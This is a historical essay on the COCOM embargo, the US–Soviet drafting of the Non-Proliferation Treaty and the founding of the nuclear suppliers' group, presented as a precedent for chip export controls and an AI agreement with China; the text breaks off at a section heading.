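# The COCOM embargo and US–Soviet cooperation on nuclear nonproliferation, as a precedent for chip controls and an AI agreement with China

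## What were COCOM and the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as COCOM, was an informal body through which the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to communist states from 1950 to 1994. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, most states have renounced nuclear weapons. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The Soviet Union was COCOM's main target and also, with the United States, one of the NPT's two leading sponsors.

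In 1968 the same US administration was keeping computers from the Soviet Union and working with it to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. That April, Soviet officials offered Britain a monopoly of their computer market, then valued at £200 million, in return for bulk sales of mid-range machines by International Computers Limited (ICL), a company the British government had helped to create by merger. According to Aldrich's *GCHQ and UK Computer Policy*, Washington treated the deal as a breach of COCOM and threatened to stop exports of computer components to Britain. Prime Minister Harold Wilson planned to stand firm but then backed down. On 1 July the American, Soviet and British governments signed the NPT. Whether the United States could similarly restrict China's access to AI chips while working with it on an AI agreement depends partly on what COCOM and the NPT each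 required, and of which countries.

### An embargo without a treaty

COCOM began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their understanding in writing. They had no treaty or executive agreement, so no government had a legal duty to take part or comply. COCOM had no power to punish violations. National courts dealt with firms that broke the embargo, and senior diplomats dealt privately with governments that did.

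Members wanted COCOM to stay informal. West German officials told OTA that a formal organization would probably collapse because some members, especially France, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. When a British MP asked what Washington had done to stop computer sales to Eastern Europe, the minister Tony Benn confirmed that the international controls covered computers but declined to reveal any country's position (Hansard, 25 October 1968).

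At first, US aid held the group together. In 1949, Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in US aid, while its two-way trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the US Battle Act of 1951, the United States could end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. No president ever did so, and after 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid. OTA found it significant that Europeans and Japanese still thought COCOM useful in 1979, long after the United States had lost this leverage.

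The members kept three lists. A munitions list covered military items, and an atomic energy list covered sources of fissionable material, nuclear reactors and reactor components. Governments rarely argued over either. Most of the work concerned the industrial list, which held dual-use goods: civilian goods, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment, that also have military uses. This list had three grades of control:

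- **International List I** held embargoed goods. A member could sell one only with an exception, a one-time permission from COCOM.
- **International List II** held goods that members could export up to a fixed number or value. Anything above that needed an exception.
- **International List III** held goods that members could sell freely, provided that the exporting government watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale to COCOM.

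Computers had their own entry, item 1565. The CIA's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960) shows that members were already discussing it in December 1959.

COCOM's decisions had to be unanimous, which in practice gave every member a veto. The United States used it most often, according to *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023). Every member had to consent both to adding an item to the control lists and to removing one. The requirement is easy to defend for additions, because a new control is of little use if one supplier ignores it. But a panel of experts complained in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that a single objection to a removal could leave the other members paying lip service to a control they no longer believed in and might undermine through lax enforcement. The rules let a government export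 despite a refusal by invoking its national interest, though a State Department official told OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

### A computer sale to Serpukhov

The Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, wanted two ICL 1906A computers, together worth over £5 million. To sell them, ICL needed export licenses from the Board of Trade, the British trade ministry. The ministry had not yet granted the licenses in early 1970, according to press cuttings in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971). In the same cuttings, ICL's managing director says Soviet customers often insisted on ordering items the embargo ruled out, so the company could not always tell whether it had won an order.

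Under COCOM's procedure, the exporter dealt only with its own government. That government could decide alone on some lower-grade equipment, under what members called national discretion. For other equipment, a government that supported the sale had to ask the whole committee for an exception, according to the National Academies panel. The government also made its own security check. For example, a British defense minister assured the Commons that licensing decisions on computer components for the Soviet Union took full account of strategic and security factors (Hansard, 1 March 1971).

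National representatives met once a week in Paris to consider exception requests, and each government studied a request at home before its representative answered. The American review was the most elaborate. As OTA described it in 1979, a request went first to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade and then to a working group from the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If the group could not agree, the case went to the deputy assistant secretaries and, if necessary, to the assistant secretaries. The officials considered the machine's technical specifications, the proposed user and use, and whether the buyer could get an equivalent outside COCOM.

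COCOM's rules called for a decision on each request within 18 days, then allowed an automatic two-week postponement and further weekly extensions if the requesting government agreed. The United States broke these deadlines more often than any other member. When the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined 76 requests that other members had sent to Washington in 1977, it found that some of the American officials responsible did not know the deadlines existed.

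The United States objected to the sale of the Serpukhov computers, and Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the matter with President Nixon in December 1970. The two governments were still in talks a month later (Hansard, 14 January 1971). In July, Heath told the Commons that the United States had withdrawn its objection and that the contract would include conditions designed to keep the computers to peaceful purposes (Hansard, 2 July 1971). His statement does not mention COCOM, so it does not show how much of the bargaining took place in Paris and how much directly between London and Washington.

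It is unclear how well such conditions worked once the computers were in the Soviet Union. A technical review of one sale to Soviet users, now in the CIA's files, found no feasible change to the central processors that would prevent unapproved uses. The reviewers recommended supplying fewer disk drives and training fewer Soviet staff, and thought their full set of precautions could be reasonably effective in deterring and detecting serious misuse. An American official told OTA that "it makes us feel good" to receive the end-use letters that buyers signed, but conceded that the letters might have limited effect.

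The line between an ordinary computer and a sensitive one kept moving as technology improved. In March 1974 Nixon raised the maximum speed for computers that could be sold to communist countries under a simplified American procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second, according to the State Department's *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*. Faster machines still went through case-by-case review.

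### What the figures show

COCOM did not publish its lists, so the number of embargoed items is an estimate. The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre pieced it together from published national lists and private interviews, and OTA reprinted it. They counted 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. The count fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150, with 149 in March 1976. These counts are a poor measure of how strict the embargo was, because each item is only a heading, and members could tighten or loosen the technical limits under it without changing the count. The Carter administration told Congress in 1978 that most changes to the list updated technical descriptions.

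Approved exceptions grew much faster. They were worth $11 million in 1967, $8 million in 1968 and $214 million in 1977. American consumer prices rose by roughly 80 percent from 1967 to 1977, so the increase adjusted for inflation was about elevenfold. Computers made up most of the 1977 total. OTA puts approved computer requests that year at $168 million and calls this 63 percent of the total, but $168 million is about 79 percent of $214 million.

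The fate of individual requests looks like this in OTA's figures:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that COCOM refused. COCOM refused no American request in any of the four years, although about two-fifths of all requests came from the United States. The United States was the strictest member and, because of its lead in computers, also the most frequent applicant, so its partners suspected it of using the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage. The National Academies panel later looked for evidence of this and found none, but the suspicion still mattered because the system depended on goodwill.

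A refusal rate of under 3 percent does not seem enough to show that COCOM was a formality. Governments could withdraw a request before it failed, and in 1976 the 36 withdrawn requests were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of approved ones. The figures also exclude sales for which nobody requested approval. The National Academies panel observed that most firms try to avoid the cost of a rejected application, and that American firms in doubt about the rules tended to turn business away. The bulk sale that Wilson gave up in 1968 may never have become a formal request either.

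The statistics leave out smuggling and exports that governments never submitted to COCOM. France told Washington in 1969 that it would help Romania produce a computer and the integrated circuits for it, then refused to submit the case to COCOM, as Samuels reported to Nixon in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries* (1972). Approval, however, did not guarantee delivery. Four exceptionally large computer sales were approved between 1973 and 1975, but none took place.

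For these reasons, the exception figures are a poor guide to how much trade the embargo prevented. American officials relied on their own judgment instead. Johnson (1973) wrote that the agencies that reviewed COCOM for Nixon in January 1973 all called it effective and agreed that the United States generally wanted wider controls than its partners did. As a remedy, the Defense Department wanted a campaign to persuade the allies of the embargo's military value, while State and Commerce wanted to cut the embargo list to the minimum that a sound strategic case could support.

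### The nuclear bargain

COCOM's atomic energy list covered the same kind of goods as the NPT, and the two systems could conflict there. In 1973 the West German company Kraftwerk Union reached terms with the Soviet Union for a $600 million nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad. The United States and Britain objected in COCOM in January 1975. They claimed they were objecting because the Soviet Union had never agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear plants. West Germany announced in March 1976 that the project was over. The official reason was a dispute over electricity for West Berlin, but OTA reports much speculation that the American objections had ended the project, and further speculation that the United States was really concerned about the American reactor maker Westinghouse.

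Moscow was not breaking the NPT by keeping inspectors out, whatever its true reason. The treaty requires inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had. Every other state that joins does so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has tested a bomb since.

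The five may keep their weapons, but Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The other parties promise in Article II not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them.

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the IAEA to check that nuclear material does not go from civilian use into weapons. Each state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare the operators' records with what they count and measure, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Safeguards are supposed to make it likely that others will find out early enough to respond if a government decides to build a bomb, but they cannot physically stop it. Article III also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment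 specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

In return, Article IV recognizes the right of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. It makes no exception for communist states, yet Western governments kept reactors on the COCOM embargo list against the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's founders.

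In Article VI, each party promises to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and no inspectorate checks progress. Governments without nuclear weapons have complained about this ever since, with some justice, because the IAEA can verify that they keep their side of the bargain.

The treaty is also fairly easy to leave. A party can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty sets no penalty for cheating. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

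The COCOM embargo depended on agreement among Western suppliers and required nothing from the Soviet Union, which had no seat or vote in COCOM and had made no commitments to it. The NPT, by contrast, could hardly have worked without Soviet consent, since the Soviet Union could have supplied weapons technology to its own allies and clients. The treaty also needed the consent of third parties, the states whose access to nuclear weapons it was meant to limit.

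### From 1949 to 1994

COCOM did not last long after the Soviet bloc collapsed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in June 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration, which had stood almost alone in defending the old controls, yielded to allies who wanted freer trade with Eastern Europe. A year later the members, by then 17, halved a core list of dual-use goods that they had already cut by a third. According to Tech Monitor, this allowed Western firms to sell minicomputers and personal computers to the Soviets. In 1992 the members set up a forum with reforming former communist states, which were to build their own export controls in exchange for relaxations of the embargo, according to *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), an archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file.

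In 1993 British ministers wanted Russia involved in COCOM's successor from the beginning, so that it would not be joining a body whose terms COCOM's members had already settled, according to the same archive's *Pages 49-50 from FCO 177-1357* (2023). The United States, meanwhile, was proposing a side agreement on highly sensitive items that members should not supply to Russia. The American list included nuclear items, and a British official asked whether this duplicated existing work on nonproliferation, according to *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023). COCOM closed in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, included Russia and, as Marks points out, gave no member a veto over another's exports.

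| Year | COCOM | Nuclear nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–50 | Western governments agree on the framework in November 1949; COCOM starts work in January 1950 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in August 1949 |
| 1957 | Members end the stricter embargo on China that dated from the Korean War | The IAEA comes into being |
| 1968 | American opposition stops ICL's bulk computer sale to Moscow | The NPT opens for signature on 1 July |
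| 1970–71 | Washington drops its objection to the Serpukhov computers in 1971 | The NPT enters into force in March 1970 |
| 1975 | The United States and Britain object to the Kaliningrad reactor | Nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, begin meeting in London |
| 1980 | After the invasion of Afghanistan, members adopt a policy of no exceptions for the Soviet Union | NPT parties hold their second review conference |
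| 1990–92 | Members cut the dual-use list twice and set up a forum with former communist states | China and France join the NPT in 1992 |
| 1994 | COCOM closes on 31 March | The NPT remains in force; parties prepare for a 1995 decision on extending it |

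## How did Washington and Moscow write the treaty together during the embargo?

The two governments took almost three years to write the treaty, from the first American draft in August 1965 to signature in July 1968. For the first sixteen months they argued mainly about West Germany. The fullest American account is the State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a secret history that the department released in 2018. Robert Lambert wrote its chapter on the treaty from the telegrams and memoranda of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which drafted most American proposals. ACDA often disagreed with the State Department, and the chapter mostly gives ACDA's side.

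Much of the work took place in Geneva, at a disarmament committee of eighteen nations: five from NATO (though France never took its seat), five from the Soviet alliance and eight nonaligned. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee and bargained over the text in private before the other members saw it.

### A NATO fleet with German sailors

Both powers wanted fewer nuclear states, but they worried about different countries. In August 1964, before China's first nuclear test that October, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a Chinese bomb might soon lead to ten nuclear powers, and later twenty. It was most worried about India. Soviet diplomats talked mainly about West Germany, particularly an American plan for NATO.

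The plan for a multilateral nuclear force dated from December 1960. According to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), the United States would transfer five submarines with Polaris nuclear missiles to NATO, while coded locks kept the decision to fire with the American president. Since the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, many Europeans had doubted that Washington would defend them if its own territory was exposed to attack. American officials hoped that a share in the force would stop the allies from building their own bombs. Only West Germany strongly supported the plan. In 1964 Washington added that the crews would be multinational, so German sailors would work beside the missiles.

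Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told Secretary of State Dean Rusk late that year that Moscow would treat the force in any form as a hostile act. Locks and assurances did not reassure him, because a government could change its policy and remove them. His objection is fair and applies to any promise of restraint. It explains why the Soviets kept asking for a ban in the treaty itself.

The force had its strongest backers in the US State Department, while the Defense Department thought it redundant. ACDA's director, William Foster, warned in April 1965 that by holding up the treaty to protect the force, the United States might end up with neither.

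The rival drafts of 1965 did not resolve the problem. The American draft of 17 August would have stopped nuclear powers from transferring weapons into the *national* control of another country, and from increasing the number of states or organizations able to use them independently. It would still have allowed a European force that decided by majority vote, provided that a nuclear power such as Britain gave up its own weapons to the force. Britain publicly opposed this "European option". The Soviet draft of 24 September would also have barred transfers to groups of states, as well as any right to take part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Its restrictions extended to allied soldiers under NATO command.

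Read literally, the Soviet text would have banned existing NATO arrangements, such as keeping American warheads on West German aircraft under American custody. For months it was unclear whether Moscow meant to challenge those arrangements or only to prevent the fleet.

### "To any recipient whatsoever"

Soviet diplomats were harsher in public than in private. In March 1966 a member of their Geneva delegation told the Americans that the draft was not aimed at existing arrangements. In June another, Vorontsov, said the concern was German "physical access" to nuclear weapons. Rusk took this as an opening and wrote a short draft that banned physical access.

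Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, pointed out that allied troops were already transporting American nuclear weapons and attaching them to their own planes and missiles, so Rusk's draft would have invited the Soviets to attack the practice. The draft went no further. On 28 June Foster nevertheless assured the Geneva committee that the allies could not transport or attach the weapons. The U.S. State Department's own history says that his statement, which a military officer in Washington had drafted, "was not accurate".

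Vorontsov had meanwhile suggested that the only way out might be general language that each side could interpret somewhat differently. This is close to what happened, though it took another six months.

On 24 September 1966, during talks between Rusk and Gromyko in New York, Foster proposed a ban on transfers to non-nuclear states "through" military alliances. The Soviet delegate, Aleksei Roshchin, wanted "to" alliances. Foster's wording would stop Washington from using NATO as a channel to Bonn. Roshchin's would also stop NATO from owning weapons as a body, and Foster thought spelling this out would humiliate the West Germans. The State Department's legal adviser suggested leaving the recipient out altogether. This led to a third version, which covered alliances without naming them by banning transfer "to any recipient whatsoever".

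Neither side accepted the "whatsoever" wording at first. On 28 September the negotiators tried another text, which banned transfers "individually or collectively", and Washington rejected it. Rusk wrote that President Johnson had no intention of handing over American weapons but could not sign a treaty as if the alliance did not exist. When Rusk offered the "whatsoever" wording again on 10 October, Gromyko objected that it still allowed transfer into collective hands. Five weeks later the Soviets put the phrase into their own draft. On 5 December the negotiators settled on a version that Foster recommended accepting, and it became the basis of Article I.

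West German policy had also shifted. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told Johnson in late September that he was not pressing for shared ownership of nuclear weapons for the time being. After the government changed that autumn, the new foreign minister, Willy Brandt, told Rusk to forget the European option, though he was not sure that his cabinet would agree. In January 1967 Foster and the West German ambassador had a long talk about the draft, a European federation and NATO planning, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967). The West Germans still wanted to know which words in the text would keep their options open.

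In April 1967 Foster gave Roshchin the answers that Washington had been giving its allies:

- The treaty would prohibit the transfer of bombs and warheads, or of ownership or control over them, to anyone, including a multinational force.
- It would not cover missiles and aircraft without their warheads.
- It would not cover nuclear planning within NATO, or American weapons on allied soil that stayed under American control.
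- A federated European state could inherit the weapons of a member that already had them.
- Once the allies decided to go to war, the treaty would no longer be controlling.

Foster did not ask for a reply, but he warned that an official Soviet objection would cause very serious problems. Roshchin answered that unilateral interpretations could not bind the Soviet Union, but he did not say they were wrong.

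The wording therefore ended the plan for a jointly owned fleet and left NATO's existing practice alone. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats this understanding on nuclear sharing as the agreement that opened the way to the treaty. The two sides seem to have agreed more on what Moscow would not challenge than on what the words meant. That was enough to get a treaty, but the understanding did not last. Selezneva notes that since 2014 Russia has claimed that NATO's arrangements violate Articles I and II.

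### The blank article

In the dispute over safeguards, Moscow unexpectedly came to favor compulsory inspections. In its 1965 draft, the United States asked states only to facilitate inspections, and the Soviet Union left inspections out of its own draft. ACDA had been ready since 1964 to accept a treaty without inspections if Moscow refused them. In September 1966, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany offered to admit IAEA inspectors if West Germany did the same. By November, the Soviets had added compulsory IAEA inspections of all non-nuclear parties to their draft. Roshchin was still willing to drop the article at the end of the month, but a few days later the Soviets had decided they wanted it.

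The obstacle now was Euratom, the nuclear agency of six West European countries, which had its own inspectors. Roshchin said this amounted to members of one military bloc inspecting each other. Foster replied that Euratom's members would not switch to the IAEA immediately. He proposed that the IAEA verify Euratom's work, and that the two agencies have three years to arrange this. An early version of the proposal would have applied IAEA inspections in full if the agencies had not agreed by then. Euratom rejected that clause, and the French feared East European inspectors would use their visits for espionage. The Soviets rejected any mention of Euratom safeguards, whether or not the IAEA verified them.

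With the Geneva committee due to reopen on 18 May 1967, Washington proposed publishing the draft with the disputed parts left blank. West Germany and Italy opposed this, then reluctantly agreed. The Soviets responded with additions, including a preamble that mentioned a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. On 27 May Foster flatly rejected the additions and suggested that each side might present its own draft. Roshchin objected that this would violate their tacit agreement to work together. By 7 June the two delegations had agreed on a common text, with Article III left blank. On 24 August each government presented that same draft to the committee, with Article III still blank.

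A solution had already been suggested in June, when a Belgian observer proposed letting states make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or in association with other States". Others noted that Latin America's new treaty on a nuclear-free zone had a similar clause, and Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation reacted well to that version. The final Article III lets states negotiate with the IAEA individually or together with others. Euratom could therefore negotiate as a group, and the Soviets did not have to accept its name in the treaty. The two powers filled in the blank Article III in identical drafts on 18 January 1968 and presented a joint draft on 11 March.

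Timerbaev and George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel, formed the best-known partnership of the negotiation. Nonproliferation specialists William Potter and Sarah Bidgood write in *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, published by War on the Rocks, that the two men agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike near Lake Geneva. Timerbaev later credited their "deep mutual trust" with resolving problems in the talks.

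The American record gives a slightly different impression. It shows Bunn telling Vorontsov in September 1966 that the United States would neither change its law against transferring weapons nor sign a treaty that disturbed existing NATO arrangements. Timerbaev appears mostly as a careful editor. For example, he proposed that non-nuclear states promise not to "receive" weapons instead of not to "accept" them, and Article II uses "receive". But Foster, Fisher and Roshchin did most of the recorded bargaining, and the largest step, giving up the fleet, was a political decision made well above their level. Trust between Bunn and Timerbaev probably helped most where their governments already wanted to agree.

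### What the other countries wanted

The non-nuclear states saw little of the joint drafting until the text was nearly finished. In September 1965, the eight nonaligned members of the disarmament committee had asked that the treaty be accompanied or followed by tangible steps toward nuclear disarmament. That November, the UN General Assembly agreed that the treaty should contain an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Washington and Moscow both voted for the resolution, but neither wanted to make the treaty wait for disarmament.

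India was the hardest case because China, its hostile nuclear neighbor, would not sign. Its foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, told Foster in April 1967 that India could be bombed out of existence before the United Nations had finished debating. India wanted the nuclear powers to declare that they would respond to any nuclear threat. The Soviets supplied two drafts of a declaration but refused to weaken the Security Council veto. Foster said that an instant American response would raise constitutional problems. In May, Rusk decided to offer assurances only if the United States could not get the treaty without them.

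The final text met some of the demands and put others off:

| Demand | Supporters included | Outcome in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on nuclear disarmament | The nonaligned eight, Japan | Article VI promises negotiations |
| Inspections for every state | India, Japan, Canada | Only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept them; the United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants voluntarily |
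| A right to peaceful nuclear explosions | India | Article V keeps the devices with nuclear powers, which promise to share the benefits |
| A right to form nuclear-free zones | Mexico | Article VII recognizes it |
| A limit on the treaty's duration | Japan | The treaty runs for 25 years, after which a conference decides on its extension |
| Reviews every five years | Japan | A review after five years, and further ones if a majority asks |
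| Protection against nuclear attack | India | Nothing in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution in June 1968 |

The two chairmen had planned some of their concessions. In May 1967 the Soviets proposed an article on the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Foster wanted to save it as a later concession to the non-nuclear states. He expected them to argue about it instead of attacking compulsory inspections. The article went into the June draft anyway. It promised an exchange of information, and by 1968 the other governments had got equipment and materials added, a real gain for countries that wanted reactors.

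They won much less on disarmament. They had asked for specific measures, such as an end to all nuclear tests and to the production of material for bombs, but got only a promise to negotiate. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained and has never joined the treaty.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain became the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep the original text and receive other states' signatures and ratifications. In July 1965, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had suggested having three depositaries to meet West German wishes. This let East Germany join through Moscow, so that Washington and Bonn, which did not recognize it, would not have to deal with it. The treaty could not take effect until all three depositaries and forty other states had ratified it, so either superpower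 could have blocked it.

### Trade policy during the talks

The U.S. State Department history does not mention COCOM or East–West trade in its account of the talks from January 1964 to December 1966 and from April to June 1967. It does record many cases of linkage, the practice of making cooperation on one matter depend on concessions on another. West German officials hoped to trade their signature for Soviet concessions on reunification. The nonaligned states tied the treaty to disarmament. China gave the Vietnam War as its reason for refusing even to discuss a world disarmament conference. If Gromyko or Roshchin had made the treaty depend on computers or credits, the history would probably have mentioned it.

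This is still only one agency's history, and ACDA did not run trade policy. A Soviet complaint about the embargo could have gone to the Commerce Department or the American embassy in Moscow and never appeared in ACDA's files. Soviet records would be a better test of whether Moscow considered linking the treaty to the embargo and decided against it.

The United States relaxed some trade restrictions in these years, though not on strategic goods. In May 1966 the Johnson administration sent Congress a bill that would have let the president negotiate trade agreements with communist states and charge their goods the same tariffs as most other imports. On 7 October, between Gromyko's September and October meetings with Rusk, Johnson gave a speech in New York on reconciliation with Eastern Europe. He promised to ease export controls on hundreds of nonstrategic items. He also offered government-backed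 credit for sales to several East European countries and for American equipment for the car plant that Fiat was to build in the Soviet Union. Within days, the Commerce Department lifted controls on about 400 categories of goods.

The speech and the treaty were both part of a general effort to improve relations with Moscow, but ACDA's record contains no sign that one was traded for the other. The timing suggests a possible link, since Gromyko saw both Rusk and Johnson on 10 October. However, the recorded discussion with Rusk that day was about alliances, control of weapons and German soldiers, and Gromyko still objected to the American wording when it ended.

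Trade and the treaty did not advance together afterwards either. Congress never passed the trade bill, largely because the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. In March 1968 it also barred the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, from supporting sales to countries that supplied a nation fighting American troops. Washington and Moscow presented their joint draft of the treaty that same month. Washington stopped the British computer sale that spring, but this did not delay the treaty.

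The embargo and the cooperation did coexist, at least while the two sides were drafting the treaty. The Soviets got a treaty that kept the bomb from West Germany, and they kept negotiating while Johnson's offer to open up trade fell through. It is harder to say whether they would have tolerated a much tighter embargo, because nobody imposed one during the talks.

### Seven weeks after the signing

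On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its government's reforms. Johnson called off a visit to the Soviet Union to begin talks on limiting missiles, which he had been due to announce the next day. He still wanted the Senate to approve the NPT. The Foreign Relations Committee supported it in September, but Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, argued for delay, and the Senate adjourned for the election without voting on it.

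The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed Senate approval of the treaty by about half a year. Nixon, by then president, asked the Senate to approve it in February 1969 without making Soviet withdrawal a condition, and the Senate did so on 13 March by 83 to 15. The delay after that vote had other causes, since Moscow had not ratified the treaty either. The two governments completed their ratifications on the same day, 24 November 1969, and West Germany signed four days later. On 5 March 1970 Washington and Moscow deposited their ratification documents and the treaty took effect.

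## How did an embargoed Soviet Union become a partner in controlling nuclear exports?

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India. The United States had supplied heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty. A month later Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

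The test drew attention to gaps in the treaty. Article III covers exports of nuclear material and equipment, but not know-how. It also does not discourage exporters from selling plants that can make material for bombs, such as enrichment plants, which can raise uranium to bomb grade, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Exporters that belonged to the treaty had met under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and drawn up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under safeguards. The Soviet Union had accepted the list. France had refused to sign the NPT and stayed out of Zangger's committee, so the others feared French firms would undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards.

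The fullest account of how Washington tried to close the gap is the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of government papers with commentary. It mainly covers the American side, partly because France has closed its nuclear records to researchers.

### The approach to Moscow

Kissinger had shown little interest in the NPT under Nixon, but on 2 August 1974 he told his staff to pursue an agreement among nuclear exporters, beginning with Moscow and Paris. He reasoned that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries should share the work. He did not want Washington to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a large, public conference and a discreet meeting of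 the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the latter.

His advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one, and it had followed nonproliferation norms in its nuclear dealings. It had been less careful in the 1950s, when it helped China's nuclear program. Potter, in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* (1985), dates its strict export policy from 1958. He attributes much of that policy to narrow self-interest, since Moscow wanted to keep nuclear weapons from its traditional adversaries. But he also thinks the policy was too broad and consistent for narrow self-interest to explain it fully.

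The advisers were less sure how Moscow would feel about being the only communist government in a group of American allies. They suggested telling the Soviets that the group would be the core of a larger one that could include Soviet allies.

By 5 October the State Department had prepared a paper proposing five undertakings for talks with the Soviets, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum to the Secretary of State from 'Talks on Reactor Safeguards* (1974). Under the proposals, exporters would not help non-nuclear states acquire nuclear explosives, even for peaceful purposes, and would supply nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards. They would apply "special restraints" to enrichment and reprocessing, such as requiring inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities and favoring plants jointly owned by several countries. They would also set stringent conditions for sales to regions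 where nuclear exports could increase the risk of conflict.

An American report on the talks, now in the Ford Library, describes the Soviets as "completely willing" to go beyond the trigger list and discuss enrichment and reprocessing technology. They were also willing to discuss special restrictions on supplies to areas such as the Middle East. The Americans kept the talks away from strategy for the coming NPT review conference and from services for peaceful nuclear explosions.

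By 21 December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend a meeting of nuclear suppliers, but three other US allies had not. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, including France. France had not decided, and Japan had not replied. The Soviets accepted while Congress was passing a law that tied their trade benefits to emigration.

### What France wanted

French diplomats feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a cartel of nuclear "haves". They also worried that the other members would isolate France and press it to accept NPT obligations that it had refused in 1968. But they did not want nuclear weapons to spread, and American officials believed that France wanted itself and Britain to remain the only nuclear weapons states in Western Europe. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation than Washington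 realized.

President Ford asked Giscard to take part when they met in Martinique in December 1974. The negotiations continued until April, and by then they had become urgent because West Germany was arranging to sell Brazil nuclear technology under safeguards that Washington thought too loose. The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for three assurances, which Kissinger gave him in writing:

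- The suppliers would decide by consensus.
- Their decisions would not apply to contracts that members had already signed.
- The meetings would be informal and confidential.

Seven suppliers met in London in late April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They decided by consensus, a rule similar to COCOM's unanimity requirement, but in this group the Soviet Union had a vote. Consensus meant that the least willing member set the standard, as the French had predicted. George Vest, the State Department official in charge of the project, conceded that this was "the nature of such activities".

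The promise of confidentiality was hard to keep. In October 1975, American and British officials worried that a Financial Times article on the talks would lose them French cooperation, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023). The Soviet press apparently first mentioned the "London Club" explicitly in a 1976 report by the news agency TASS, as the British embassy in Moscow noted in *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*. The report criticized West Germany's deal with Brazil and a French deal with South Africa.

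### The guidelines

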